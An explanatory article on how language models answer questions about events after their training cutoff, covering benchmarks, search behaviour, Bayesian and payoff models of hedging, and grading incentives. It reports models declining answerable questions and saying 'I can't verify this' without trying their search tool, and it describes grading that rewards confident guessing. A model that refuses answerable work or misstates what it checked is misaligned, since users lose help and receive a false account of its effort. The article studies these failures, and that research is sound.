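# Hedging About Recent Events in Language Models

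## What a model can know about a recent event and how it can answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A model learns facts from a huge collection of documents, mostly from the web. The date after which that collection contains little or nothing is the model's knowledge cutoff. People still ask about later events, such as last week's election or this morning's resignation, and the replies range from a flat yes, through several kinds of caution, to a flat no. Strictly, a hedge is wording that lowers the confidence of an answer without withholding it ("appears to have", "as far as I know"). People also use the word loosely for refusals to answer and for remarks that cast doubt on the news itself, though these assert quite different things.

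Every model is already out of date when it is released, and the gap between its training cutoff and the present keeps growing afterwards. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists release dates beside the developers' stated cutoffs. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a cutoff of 30 April, and Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October with a cutoff in June.

### Where the training text ends

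A model's knowledge often thins out well before its stated cutoff. One reason is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens. A resignation produces a burst of articles, then years of commentary, encyclopedia entries and passing mentions. A developer who gathers text in June gets years of writing about an event from 2023 but only a few weeks of writing about an event from May. Web archives add to the lag. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found in *Dated Data* that new releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contain a good deal of old text. The effect can be large. According to *Set the Clock* (2024), LLaMA 2, an early Meta model with a 2022 cutoff, mostly answered with what was true around 2019.

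Anthropic has acknowledged the problem by publishing two dates. According to a 2025 version of its *Models overview*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ends in July 2025, but its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" only through January 2025.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimated where models' training text ends by testing them on dated news. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them. They kept 1,713, about seven a week, after checking by hand that nobody could have answered them reliably before the news broke. One question was who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024. Each model had to answer briefly and without speculating, or write "I don't know". A second model graded the answers from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and its grades agreed well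 with those of two human annotators. An algorithm called PELT then split each model's scores, in date order, into stretches with different averages. A sharp drop from one stretch to the next marks a probable end of training text.

xAI's Grok 4 averaged about 1.7 until late 2024, then fell in two steps close together, while its refusal rate rose from 6.5 to 77 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 matches the second drop but doesn't explain the first. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model may have had a full round of training on text up to early 2023 and a smaller update later. That may be so, but their results show a break in the same two weeks of February 2023 for models from nine developers, which points to a common cause in the web text or the questions.

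PELT can only fit steps, so it would show a gradual decline as one or two sudden drops. FinCutBench is better for measuring the shape of the decline. Li and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions on financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, had models answer without documents or search, and fitted a curve with a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall with questions about October 2025 and reached its floor with those about June 2026, so its knowledge declined over eight months before the stated cutoff. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 appears to drop more abruptly, from 37.0 per cent correct for January 2025 to 27.2 per cent for February, where guessing gives 25. The date of that drop is uncertain, because it ranged from July 2024 to April 2025 when Li and colleagues resampled the questions.

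Stated cutoff dates can also be too early. GPT-5.6 Sol reached its floor only in June 2026, four months after the cutoff OpenAI gives for it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warned that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its official cutoff. The exact months are less reliable than the overall pattern, because financial questions are a narrow sample and a model can sometimes work out the most likely of four options.

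For an event inside the slope, the training text may include the first reports, with hedges such as "allegedly" and "according to unnamed officials", but lack the later articles that established what happened.

### What developers add to memory

Memory here means whatever a model can state from training alone. Post-training, the later stage that uses examples, ratings and rewards to turn a text predictor into an assistant, largely determines whether the model guesses or declines at the edge of its memory. Pęzik and colleagues report that Mistral Small 3.2, from the French company Mistral, declined nearly all questions about 2025 and got all 15 it attempted wrong. A version with further training on newer text declined less, and on 252 questions beyond its own cutoff it earned full marks on 20 of them and zero on 81 per cent. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language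 Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that post-training also determines the year a model gives when asked for the current one, while its choice of verb tense follows the earlier training text.

Post-training does not reliably teach a model its correct knowledge cutoff. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok 4 for its cutoff, it answered November 2023, a year too early. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, two years before its measured knowledge ended.

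Developers can supply the dates in the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's first message. OpenAI's format guide for the gpt-oss models includes the knowledge cutoff in this message. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a poster who identifies as OpenAI staff explains that the company adds a cutoff sentence for GPT-4o mini because the model otherwise makes more mistakes about the past year. A wrong date can also make a model's answers worse. In another thread, *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, users reported that GPT-5.4 cited June 2024 as its cutoff and would not "state reliably" anything later, although one of them got it to provide news from as late as June 2025 without search.

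If the system prompt includes today's date, the model can work out how many months have passed since its training data ends, but not what happened during them. Information about yesterday's events has to come from the user's message or from search, a tool that fetches current web pages and gives them to the model as it answers.

### Who decides whether to search

A chatbot with a search tool does not use it for every question. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* states that ChatGPT "may search the web automatically" when current information would help, and that users can also start a search manually. In the systems that researchers have examined, the model largely determines when to search, subject to any guidance in the system prompt.

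Models differ widely in how often they search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 user prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok 4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. To separate the effect of the model from that of its instructions, they moved search instructions between OpenAI models, using system prompts that outsiders had reconstructed. With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, o4-mini cut its searches from 634 to 478, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat itself, so the instructions had a smaller effect than the choice of model.

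Models also sometimes fail to search when they need to. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025; revised version reporting tests from August 2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 288 questions about offices and roles that had changed hands after the models' cutoffs, in the style of "Who is the current CEO of Company X?". The models searched on 87.5 to 93.9 per cent of the questions and gave no correct answers when they did not search. Searching did not guarantee a correct answer either. GPT-5, the best model, got 71.4 per cent right overall, and the failed searches came mostly from poorly worded queries and from outdated or weak pages.

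Kale's questions contain words such as "currently", and such wording seems to help trigger a search. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested five models, mostly from 2025, on 200 questions drawn from news of 17 and 18 November 2025. Their score is the number of questions on which a model searched and answered correctly, minus roughly the number on which it skipped the search, divided by the total. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a cue such as a year or the word "recent", and 0.57 to 0.58 on questions without one. Mistral Small skipped the search on 152 of 191 questions and abstained on 90 of those, but it was right on 38 of the 39 questions for which it did search. It had been instructed to search only for current information or obscure facts. GPT-5 mini did not receive this instruction because of a quirk in the test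 software. Grok 4 Fast did receive it and still searched on about nine questions in ten, so the instruction alone cannot explain why Mistral Small searched so much less.

Models can also search too much. Searching helps with questions that have an answer, but *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it makes models worse at abstaining on questions that have none, particularly when the pages they fetch are irrelevant.

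### Seven replies to one question

Suppose Elena Varga, finance minister of a fictional country, resigned yesterday at noon. Her office published the letter, and by evening Reuters and all the national newspapers had reported the story. Today someone asks a chatbot whether Varga has resigned. Someone else, who hasn't heard about the resignation, asks it whom to write to about the budget.

| Form of answer | Sample reply | What would make it false |
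|---|---|---|
| Plain confirmation | "Yes. Elena Varga resigned as finance minister yesterday." | She did not resign |
| Attributed report | "Reuters says that Varga resigned yesterday." | Reuters published no such thing |
| Hedge | "Varga appears to have resigned yesterday, though I may be missing later developments." | Little; it misleads if the evidence is much stronger than the wording |
| Abstention | "I can't verify this. My training data ends in June." | The model could have checked, or its data ends later |
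| Casting doubt | "Reports of Varga's resignation are unconfirmed." | Somebody with the standing to confirm it has done so |
| Denial | "No, Varga has not resigned. She remains finance minister." | She did resign |
| Confident stale answer | "Write to the finance minister, Elena Varga." | She no longer holds the post |

Attributing the story to Reuters is a weaker claim than confirming it. If Reuters had got the story wrong, "Reuters says" would still be true, and the reader would know where the error came from. But the chatbot needs a Reuters article to cite, and a model without search or a pasted document does not have one.

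Denial and the stale answer both rest on a stale fact, a statement that was true at the cutoff and has since become false. A user who asks about the resignation and receives a denial at least sees that it conflicts with what they have heard, as users did with ChatGPT's replies about the capture of Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro. A user who asks about the budget notices nothing wrong and writes to the wrong person. The budget question also has no word such as "today" or "latest" to prompt a search. A question such as "What will Varga put in next month's budget?" is harder still, because it contains a false premise that the model would have to correct before answering.

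### Statements about the speaker and statements about the world

Abstaining is a statement about the speaker and casting doubt is a statement about the world, though both can sound like the same cautious refusal to endorse the news. A chatbot with no search can truthfully write "I cannot verify this" an hour or a year after Varga's resignation, but a Reuters editor who has the letter could not. "This is unconfirmed" is equally true or false whoever writes it, and it is false once Varga's office has published the letter and the newspapers have checked it.

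Statements about a model's own information and statements about the world also need different evidence. A model needs only a correct cutoff date to report that its training data ends in June, but it needs current news to report that nobody has confirmed a resignation. Its lack of data after June is not evidence either way. Real replies often shift within a sentence from "I have no information about a resignation" to "there is no credible information about a resignation", which is a claim about everybody's information.

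A model's statement about itself can still be false. Mistral Small had access to a search tool when it abstained, and when a model with that access says "I can't verify this", it means "I haven't tried". A model can also misreport its own memory. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models for dated economic facts, such as the inflation rate in a given month, and separately had them choose between "I know this value" and "I do not know this value". GPT-5 answered 76 per cent of the facts correctly, excluding those that a simple guess from the previous month would get right, but claimed to know only 38 per cent of all the facts in the test. It still chose the right value for 61 per cent of those it said it didn't know, where guessing would give about 27 per cent. Some of these denials may be fair, since picking a value out of four takes less than knowing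 it. Even so, "I don't know" from a model is weak evidence that the fact is missing from its memory. There is little such doubt about something that happened yesterday, because without search or a document the model has no record of it.

Sometimes "unconfirmed" is the right word. On the morning of Varga's resignation, an anonymous account posts at nine o'clock that she is leaving. At 9:40 one newspaper reports the same, citing two unnamed officials, and the ministry declines to comment. Until her letter appears at noon, the news is unconfirmed, and a chatbot that replied "Yes, she has resigned" would be wrong because she has not resigned yet. A good reply at ten would name the newspaper, mention that its sources are anonymous and add that the ministry has not commented, which a chatbot can do only if it has searched. Without search, the model has the same information at ten o'clock as at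 two, so if it correctly writes "unconfirmed" in the morning, it does so by luck.

Models with search have the same problem to a lesser degree. The newspaper's article from twenty to ten may stay online all day with its cautious wording unchanged, and OpenAI warns that search results can be incomplete or outdated. If a chatbot finds only that page at two in the afternoon and repeats its wording without saying when it was written, it gives a false account of what is known by then.

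## When a hedge is worth more than a plain answer

How cautious a chatbot should be about a recent event depends on how likely its answer is to be right and how much a mistake would harm the reader. Probability theory offers a way to choose a reply based on these two quantities. The rates, probabilities and payoffs below are invented to illustrate the reasoning, except those attributed to a named source.

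### How quickly a remembered fact goes stale

Someone asks a chatbot without search who the finance minister is. The model's memory is 18 months old, and according to that memory the minister is Elena Varga. Suppose that finance ministers in her country leave at a constant rate of 0.25 a year, which makes the average term four years. A constant rate means that a new minister is as likely to leave next week as one who has served for a decade. Over a short interval of d years, Varga stays in office with probability 1 − 0.25d. Multiplying that probability over all the short intervals in t years gives the usual formula for exponential decay:

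probability that she is still minister = e^(−0.25t)

For 18 months, t is 1.5 and e^(−0.375) is about 0.69, so the model has a 69 per cent chance of being right if it names Varga. These figures for three invented rates show that the rate matters as much as the age of the memory.

| Average time between changes | Memory 6 months old | 18 months old | 36 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 98% | 93% | 86% |
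| 4 years | 88% | 69% | 47% |
| 1 year | 61% | 22% | 5% |

Chatbots don't calculate this probability before they answer, but the formula gives the confidence that their wording ought to convey. There are two easy ways to get the age of the memory wrong. The first is to rely on the stated cutoff, which can make the memory look more recent than it is. If the model in the example last had good coverage eight months before its cutoff, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did, its memory is effectively 26 months old and the probability falls to 58 per cent. The second is to treat the cutoff as the present, which in effect sets t to zero, so the formula gives 100 per cent.

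A constant rate of turnover is a poor fit for offices with fixed terms. US presidents rarely leave office between inaugurations, and a model trained before an election has the date of the next inauguration, when the office may change hands, in its training data. For such an office, the probability that the incumbent is still in place stays close to 100 per cent until that date and then drops sharply.

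### What a surprising report is worth as evidence

A user who asks whether Varga has resigned gives the model some evidence of a resignation, because people ask about a resignation more often when there has been one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a resignation after the question equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the question is if Varga has resigned than if Varga has not.

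Suppose the prior, the probability of a resignation before the question arrives, is 2 per cent, or odds of 1 to 49. That is about the chance that a minister leaves in any particular month at 0.25 departures a year. Suppose also that 1 user in 100 mentions the resignation if it has happened, and 1 in 5,000 mentions it if it has not, because of a rumour or a confusion of names. The likelihood ratio is 50, so a mention raises the odds to 50 to 49, or about 50 per cent. The model then searches and finds news reports of the resignation. If such results are 100 times more likely when the minister has resigned, the odds rise to 5,000 to 49, or about 99 per cent.

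The model's lack of any memory of the resignation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds. At 50 per cent, a denial is about as likely to be wrong as right, so on these numbers the model never had good reason to deny the resignation after the user asked. It had good reason to be cautious until the results arrived, and hardly any afterwards.

The 2 per cent prior is also low for ordinary political news because it covers only one month. If the user asks only whether Varga has left office, and the memory is 18 months old, the decay formula gives a prior of 31 per cent. The same likelihood ratio of 50 then raises it to 96 per cent before any search. A model that ignores the time since its cutoff will therefore overestimate the chance that Varga is still minister and underestimate the chance that a report of her departure is true.

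These likelihood ratios depend on who is asking and on where the reports come from. Some users invent events to see how a chatbot reacts, and even a few of them make sincere users much less believable. If 1 user in 1,000 does this with Varga's resignation, false mentions rise from 0.2 to 1.2 per 1,000 users. The likelihood ratio then drops from 50 to about 8, and the probability that Varga resigned, given the user's question, drops from 50 to about 15 per cent. Search results with a likelihood ratio of 100 would still raise that probability to 94 per cent.

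Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the search results are independent of the user's message, given whether the event happened. A hoax can violate this condition, because the search may return the same pages that spread the hoax and prompted the question. Where hoaxes of this kind are common, such results might be only three times as likely when the event is real as when it is not, which would leave the probability at 75 per cent.

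Copied reports cause a similar error, because the number of pages reporting an event is much less informative than the number of people who checked it. Suppose one newspaper's story has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the probability from 50 to 83 per cent. Two other sites then rewrite the story without checking it. A model that counts all three as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 125 and reaches 99 per cent, although the rewrites added no evidence.

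An empty search is also evidence, and its strength depends on how reliably the search finds real events. If a search finds reports of 95 per cent of real resignations, finding none lowers the probability of a resignation from 50 to about 5 per cent. If it finds only 70 per cent of them, the probability falls only to 24 per cent. Given how often searches failed in Kale's tests, an empty result should often be treated like the second case. It is even weaker evidence ten minutes after the event, before anyone has written about it.

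### Putting a price on each reply

To decide what to write, a model needs a ranking of the possible outcomes as well as a probability. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, ranks them from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It warns that this order is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty. Its rule of thumb is that a model should mention its uncertainty whenever that would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake could be expensive or dangerous. It lists information made out of date by the knowledge cutoff as one cause of uncertainty.

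One of its examples is a question about the population of Paraguay. The approved reply searches the web and gives an estimate of 6,972,807 for January 2025. The disapproved reply gives the 2022 census count of 6,109,644 as the current figure and adds that this knowledge is probably out of date. The 14 per cent gap is far too large for two or three years of population growth, so most of it must come from the difference between a census count and a United Nations estimate. The approved reply gives a newer number but does not tell the user that the sources disagree.

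The ranking comes from the version of 27 October 2025, and OpenAI has revised the document several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The latest revision, announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganises the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them "philosophically and practically similar". These sources suggest that the general aim is the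 same, but they do not establish that the five-step ranking survives in the newest version, so the ranking is best cited as OpenAI's position in October 2025.

In any case, the document is a statement of intent. OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), by two OpenAI employees, calls it "a north star".

A ranking gives an order but no distances, and a model needs distances to decide when to hedge. Take payoffs of 1 for a confident right answer, 0.6 for a hedged right answer, 0 for abstaining, −1 for a hedged wrong answer and −3 for a confident wrong answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average payoffs are:

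- plain answer: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3
- hedged answer: 0.6p − (1 − p) = 1.6p − 1
- abstention: 0

A hedged answer beats abstention when 1.6p is greater than 1, which means p above 0.625. A plain answer beats a hedged one when 4p − 3 is greater than 1.6p − 1, which means p above about 0.833. So the model should abstain below 62.5 per cent, hedge from there to 83.3 per cent and answer plainly above that. Hedging scores 0.4 less than a plain answer if the answer is right and 2 more if it is wrong, so it is better until the odds of being right reach 5 to 1, which is the same upper cut-off.

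A denial is also a confident answer, so it scores −3 if the event took place. In the case of Varga's resignation, the payoffs are as follows.

| Reply | After the user's question (50% likely) | After the search results (99% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confirmation | −0.98 | 0.96 |
| Hedged confirmation | −0.19 | 0.58 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged denial | −0.21 | −0.98 |
| Plain denial | −1.02 | −2.96 |

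Before the search, abstaining is the best of these responses and a plain denial is the worst. After the search, a hedge is worth less than two-thirds as much as a plain confirmation. Casting doubt scores badly both before and after. By the day after, casting doubt can be right only if she did not resign, so it has at most the same 50 per cent chance of being right as a denial, and it is worded just as confidently.

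Denial would be the best reply if the probability of the event were below one in six. With a prior of 2 per cent, this means the likelihood ratio for the user's question must be below 9.8. The ratio in the example with testers was about 8, just under that limit, so one could defend a denial from a chatbot whose users often invent events. That defence is weak if the chatbot has a search tool, because it could have checked.

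The same thresholds correspond to ages of a remembered fact. If ministers serve four years on average, the probability that the minister is still in office drops below 83.3 per cent when the memory is just under nine months old, and below 62.5 per cent at about 23 months. Between those ages the model should hedge, and after that it should abstain or search. GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff was already four months old when OpenAI released it, so it could name such a minister plainly from memory for less than five months after release. Dating the claim avoids part of the problem. "In April the finance minister was Elena Varga" remains true after she leaves, and a reader who needs the current name can see that the sentence covers only April.

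### What a search is worth

A search is worth the difference between the best average payoff with it and the best without it. Without a search, the best reply about Varga is to abstain, which earns 0. The search that finds 95 per cent of real resignations has a 48 per cent chance of turning up reports, in which case a plain confirmation earns 0.96. Otherwise, a resignation is only about 5 per cent likely, and a plain denial earns 0.80. The weighted average is 0.88, close to the maximum of 1. With the weaker search, which finds 70 per cent of resignations, a model that finds nothing should give a hedged denial instead of a plain one, and the average falls to 0.49. Either gain is large compared with the harm of waiting a few seconds, unless a delay would be unusually harmful to the user.

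Searching helps less when the model is already almost sure, which is one reason not to search every time. A plain answer that is 97 per cent likely to be right scores 0.88 on average, so even a perfect search could add only 0.12.

Real searches are also less reliable than the good one in this example. GPT-5 scored 71.4 per cent overall in Kale's tests and got nothing right without searching, which implies that it was right on between 76 and 82 per cent of the questions for which it searched. With the payoffs above, an answer at that level still calls for a hedge. Kale chose questions that are hard to answer from stale memory, so the figure may be too low for ordinary news. It is also an average over searches of varying quality, which a model can often judge for itself. A model should answer plainly when its search returns this morning's report from a major agency, but not when it returns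 an undated staff page.

All these results depend on the five payoffs. If a hedged right answer were worth less than a third of a confident one, hedging would never be the best choice, and the model should switch from abstaining to answering plainly at 75 per cent. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much readers lose from a hedge. A higher penalty for confident errors favours hedging. At −10, the model should hedge until it is 95.7 per cent sure, which may suit a question about a medicine recall. But the 99 per cent reached after the search is above even that threshold. To justify a hedge there, the penalty for a confident error would have to be about 42 times the reward for a confident right answer.

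### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guesses

Language models often give a specific wrong answer when "I don't know" would have served the reader better. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood and traces such errors to the statistics of training and to the way developers grade their models. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI.

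The first half of the argument concerns the model before post-training, when it has only learned to imitate text. Imagine a task in which half of the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random errors, and someone has to sort them. Any language model can do this sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false output is at least

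2m − V/E − δ

where m is the share of statements that the model sorts wrongly, V is the number of valid statements and E the number of possible errors. The term δ measures a kind of miscalibration, and it tends to be small after this first stage of training. Producing true statements is therefore at least as hard as recognising them. Birthdays show why this matters. No pattern lets a model work out a stranger's birthday, and every right date has 364 wrong ones beside it, so V/E is tiny and the errors are unavoidable for a calibrated model that answers. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to be wrong about at least 20 per cent of birthdays.

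Events from the last weeks before a cutoff resemble those birthdays because few documents mention them. The theorem gives a reason to expect models to invent dates, names and vote counts for such events. It explains stale answers less well, because it assumes that all the training text is true. "Elena Varga is finance minister" was true when people wrote it and became false later, so a model that reproduced its training text perfectly would still be wrong about who holds the post now.

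The bound is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer for each right one, so V/E equals 1. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions, but it leaves out abstaining, the option that matters most for an event after the cutoff.

Post-training could teach the model to abstain. According to the second half of the argument, it often doesn't because most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing raises the expected score however small p is. In an invented example, two models take a 100-question test, and both know 60 of the answers. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 right. The guesser wins by 70 points to 60 but gives 30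 wrong answers. With the payoffs used for Varga, it would lose by −20 to 60.

Kalai and colleagues looked for such grading in ten popular benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and software repair. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, and its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply with some false details. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests would not help much as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

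They propose instead changing the main tests to state a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average score is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. To get the best score, a model should answer only when its confidence is greater than t.

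The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9. For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. The Varga example also has a penalty of 3, and there a plain answer starts to beat abstention at 75 per cent. Adding the option of hedging, which the proposal leaves out, replaces that single cut-off with two, at 62.5 and 83.3 per cent.

Several school and university entrance exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties of this kind. The main new element is stating the target in the instructions. This lets a single model adapt to every target, and a tester can check whether its error rate falls as the target rises. Without a stated target, a model that often answers when unsure and one that rarely does may each score best under some penalty, and developers will disagree about which penalty is fair.

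### Where the grading argument falls short

Kalai and colleagues concede that their scheme, which sorts replies into right, wrong and "I don't know", ignores how serious an error is and the many ways to hedge. They also note that search does not remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to settle the question.

A more basic difficulty is that the argument is about incentives. It shows which behaviour earns the most points, but the paper reports no experiment in which developers changed the grading and then counted the model's guesses. How strongly training shifts a model towards or away from hedging has to be measured.

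The argument also predicts too much guessing but not too much caution. Right-or-wrong grading can explain why a model invents the name of a new minister, but not why Mistral Small 3.2 declined nearly all questions about 2025, or why GPT-5 claimed not to know many economic facts that it could pick out of a list. Something else in post-training must reward caution, and for recent events that caution can be as misplaced as a guess. The argument explains denials only partly, because "no" is a guess on a yes-or-no test, but grading gives a model no reason to prefer it to "yes".

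The proposed rule also relies on the model being able to estimate reasonably well how likely it is to be right. A model that is 90 per cent confident in answers that are right half the time will still give them under a 75 per cent target. Outdated facts are especially likely to cause this overconfidence, because thousands of documents may support a statement that stopped being true last week.

Right-or-wrong grading is useful for measuring what a model can retrieve, including things it would decline to state. Li and colleagues needed forced choices to find the limits of models' financial knowledge, because abstentions would have hidden some of that knowledge. But developers go wrong when they treat such a score as a measure of how useful a model's answers are.

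Some newer tests do penalise errors. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, subtracts a point for a wrong answer and leaves the score unchanged for an abstention, which corresponds to a target of 50 per cent. A hypothetical model with 40 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 40 abstentions would score 20 on such a test. One with 50 right and 50 wrong would score 0, although its accuracy is higher. A model that never answered would also score 0, so the score is meaningful only alongside the number of right answers. The target is also lenient, because a model that is 55 per cent confident would do better to give a plain answer, whereas under the payoffs in the Varga example it would do better to abstain.

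### Moving the threshold and improving the evidence

A developer who wants fewer false confirmations can make a model more cautious or give it better evidence. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for problems such as reading a radar screen, distinguishes these two changes. The model has some amount of evidence for each reported event. This amount is usually higher for real events than for false ones, but the two ranges overlap. The model confirms an event plainly when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The distance between the averages of the two ranges, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime") and measures how well the model can tell real events from false ones.

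In the invented figures below, the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for real and false events, and the threshold is measured from the average for false events.

| Model | d′ | Threshold | Real events confirmed | False events confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Without search, more cautious | 1 | 1.5 | 31% | 7% |
| With search | 3 | 1.5 | 93% | 7% |

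More caution cuts false confirmations from 31 to 7 per cent, but the model then confirms fewer than a third of real events. With search, the model confirms 93 per cent of real events, and false confirmations stay at 7 per cent.

When asked about an event after its training cutoff, a model without search has little to go on except the user's wording and the general plausibility of the story, so its d′ may be close to zero. If d′ is exactly zero, the model confirms real and false events at the same rate, wherever its threshold lies. Training such a model to hedge more makes it equally hesitant about both.

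The payoffs set the threshold for a plain confirmation. If real and false reports are equally common, the evidence must favour the event by at least 5 to 1. With a d′ of 1, a model following this rule confirms 13 per cent of real events and about 2 per cent of false ones. With better evidence, at a d′ of 3, it confirms 83 per cent of real events and still only about 2 per cent of false ones.

Search raises d′ only if the pages it returns are relevant and reasonably independent. A page that repeats a hoax adds to the evidence for a false event, and irrelevant pages can make a model more willing to answer without helping it tell true from false. That would fit the poorer abstention found in the work on over-searching. A test that uses only false stories cannot distinguish a better-informed model from a more hesitant one, because both will confirm fewer of them. The tester also has to ask about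 real events and count how many the model confirms.

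## Controlled experiments on the assumed date, contradicting evidence and training

A search helps only if the model treats the results as current and relies on them over older information from its training. Researchers have tested parts of this by changing one thing at a time: the date in the prompt, the passage the model reads, or the examples in its post-training. Many of these experiments use invented text or small open models, so they are better at showing why a model might hedge about or deny recent events than how often commercial chatbots do so.

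### The date a model assumes

A chatbot with today's date in its system prompt can usually repeat it, but may still write as if the present were the year in which its training text ends. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the stated year and the implied year separately. For the stated year, they gave models ten prompts, such as a request for a story that starts with the current year, and averaged the answers. For the implied year, they used verb tense. A model continuing the words "In 1960 there" will nearly always choose "was" or "were". They repeated this test with later years and took the model's present to be the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" were together more likely than the past forms. Two further probes relied on factual knowledge, one of them on specific events, but neither gave a clear year.

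In 13 base models, which have had no post-training, the tense year was on average 0.85 years away from the end of the training text. The stated year becomes stable only in post-training. Before that, the years given by OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, varied with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on sample conversations, it gave 2023 every time. Van Adrichem and colleagues then repeated this stage with altered examples. When they left out every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the stated year became 2021. When they added 200 to all the years, it became 2223. Learning to follow instructions seems to make a model give one consistent year, and the dates in the examples largely determine which year.

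The next test added "The current year is" and a target year to the system prompt, for each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo 2 1B trained on such prompts gave the target year 94.6 per cent of the time, but its tense year matched the target only 1.7 per cent of the time. Without that training, the figures were 50.7 and 1.4 per cent. Some larger models, including Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models, did better on tense, but none did so reliably.

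| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Tense year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The 1.7 per cent match rate, or six of the 351 target years, makes the problem look worse than it would be for a working chatbot. The tense year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt, so all six matches must fall within those 12 years. A prompt for 2029 moved the tense year to 2029, while a prompt for 2223 left it at 2023. Chatbots mostly run within a year or two of their cutoffs, where even this small model may have matched the prompt about half the time. Some of those matches would have occurred without any prompt, because the model's default was already in that range.

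Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried changing the model itself. Fine-tuning on examples with shifted years moved the stated year to within a year of the target in all eight versions they made. The tense year matched the target only in the version targeting 2029, and came within three years of it in two others. Weight editing, which directly alters selected numbers inside a model, was more precise. An edit aimed at tense brought the tense year within six years of all eight targets but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. An edit aimed at the stated year matched every target but left the tense year between 2020 and 2023.

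Their analysis of the internal activity of OLMo 2 7B suggests why. They found a single direction, at the position of the year in the sentence, that controls the choice of tense. They found no consistent location for the stated year, and the parts of the model that affected it changed with the wording of the question.

A model could therefore state correctly that it is December 2026 and still write that an election held last summer "will" take place. But this is an inference from two grammatical words, and the experiments did not test whether a model with mismatched years is more likely to deny an event.

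Research on the reverse task, in which models must answer as of an earlier date without using later knowledge, also suggests that a date alone is a weak instruction. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that models leaked fewer later facts when told "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" than when told "Assume today is May 1, 2009", though both set the same limit. Models also did better when the instruction came before the question than when it came after. Fine-tuning two Qwen 2.5 models to spot later facts in sample answers reduced the leaks by about 42 and 38 percentage points.

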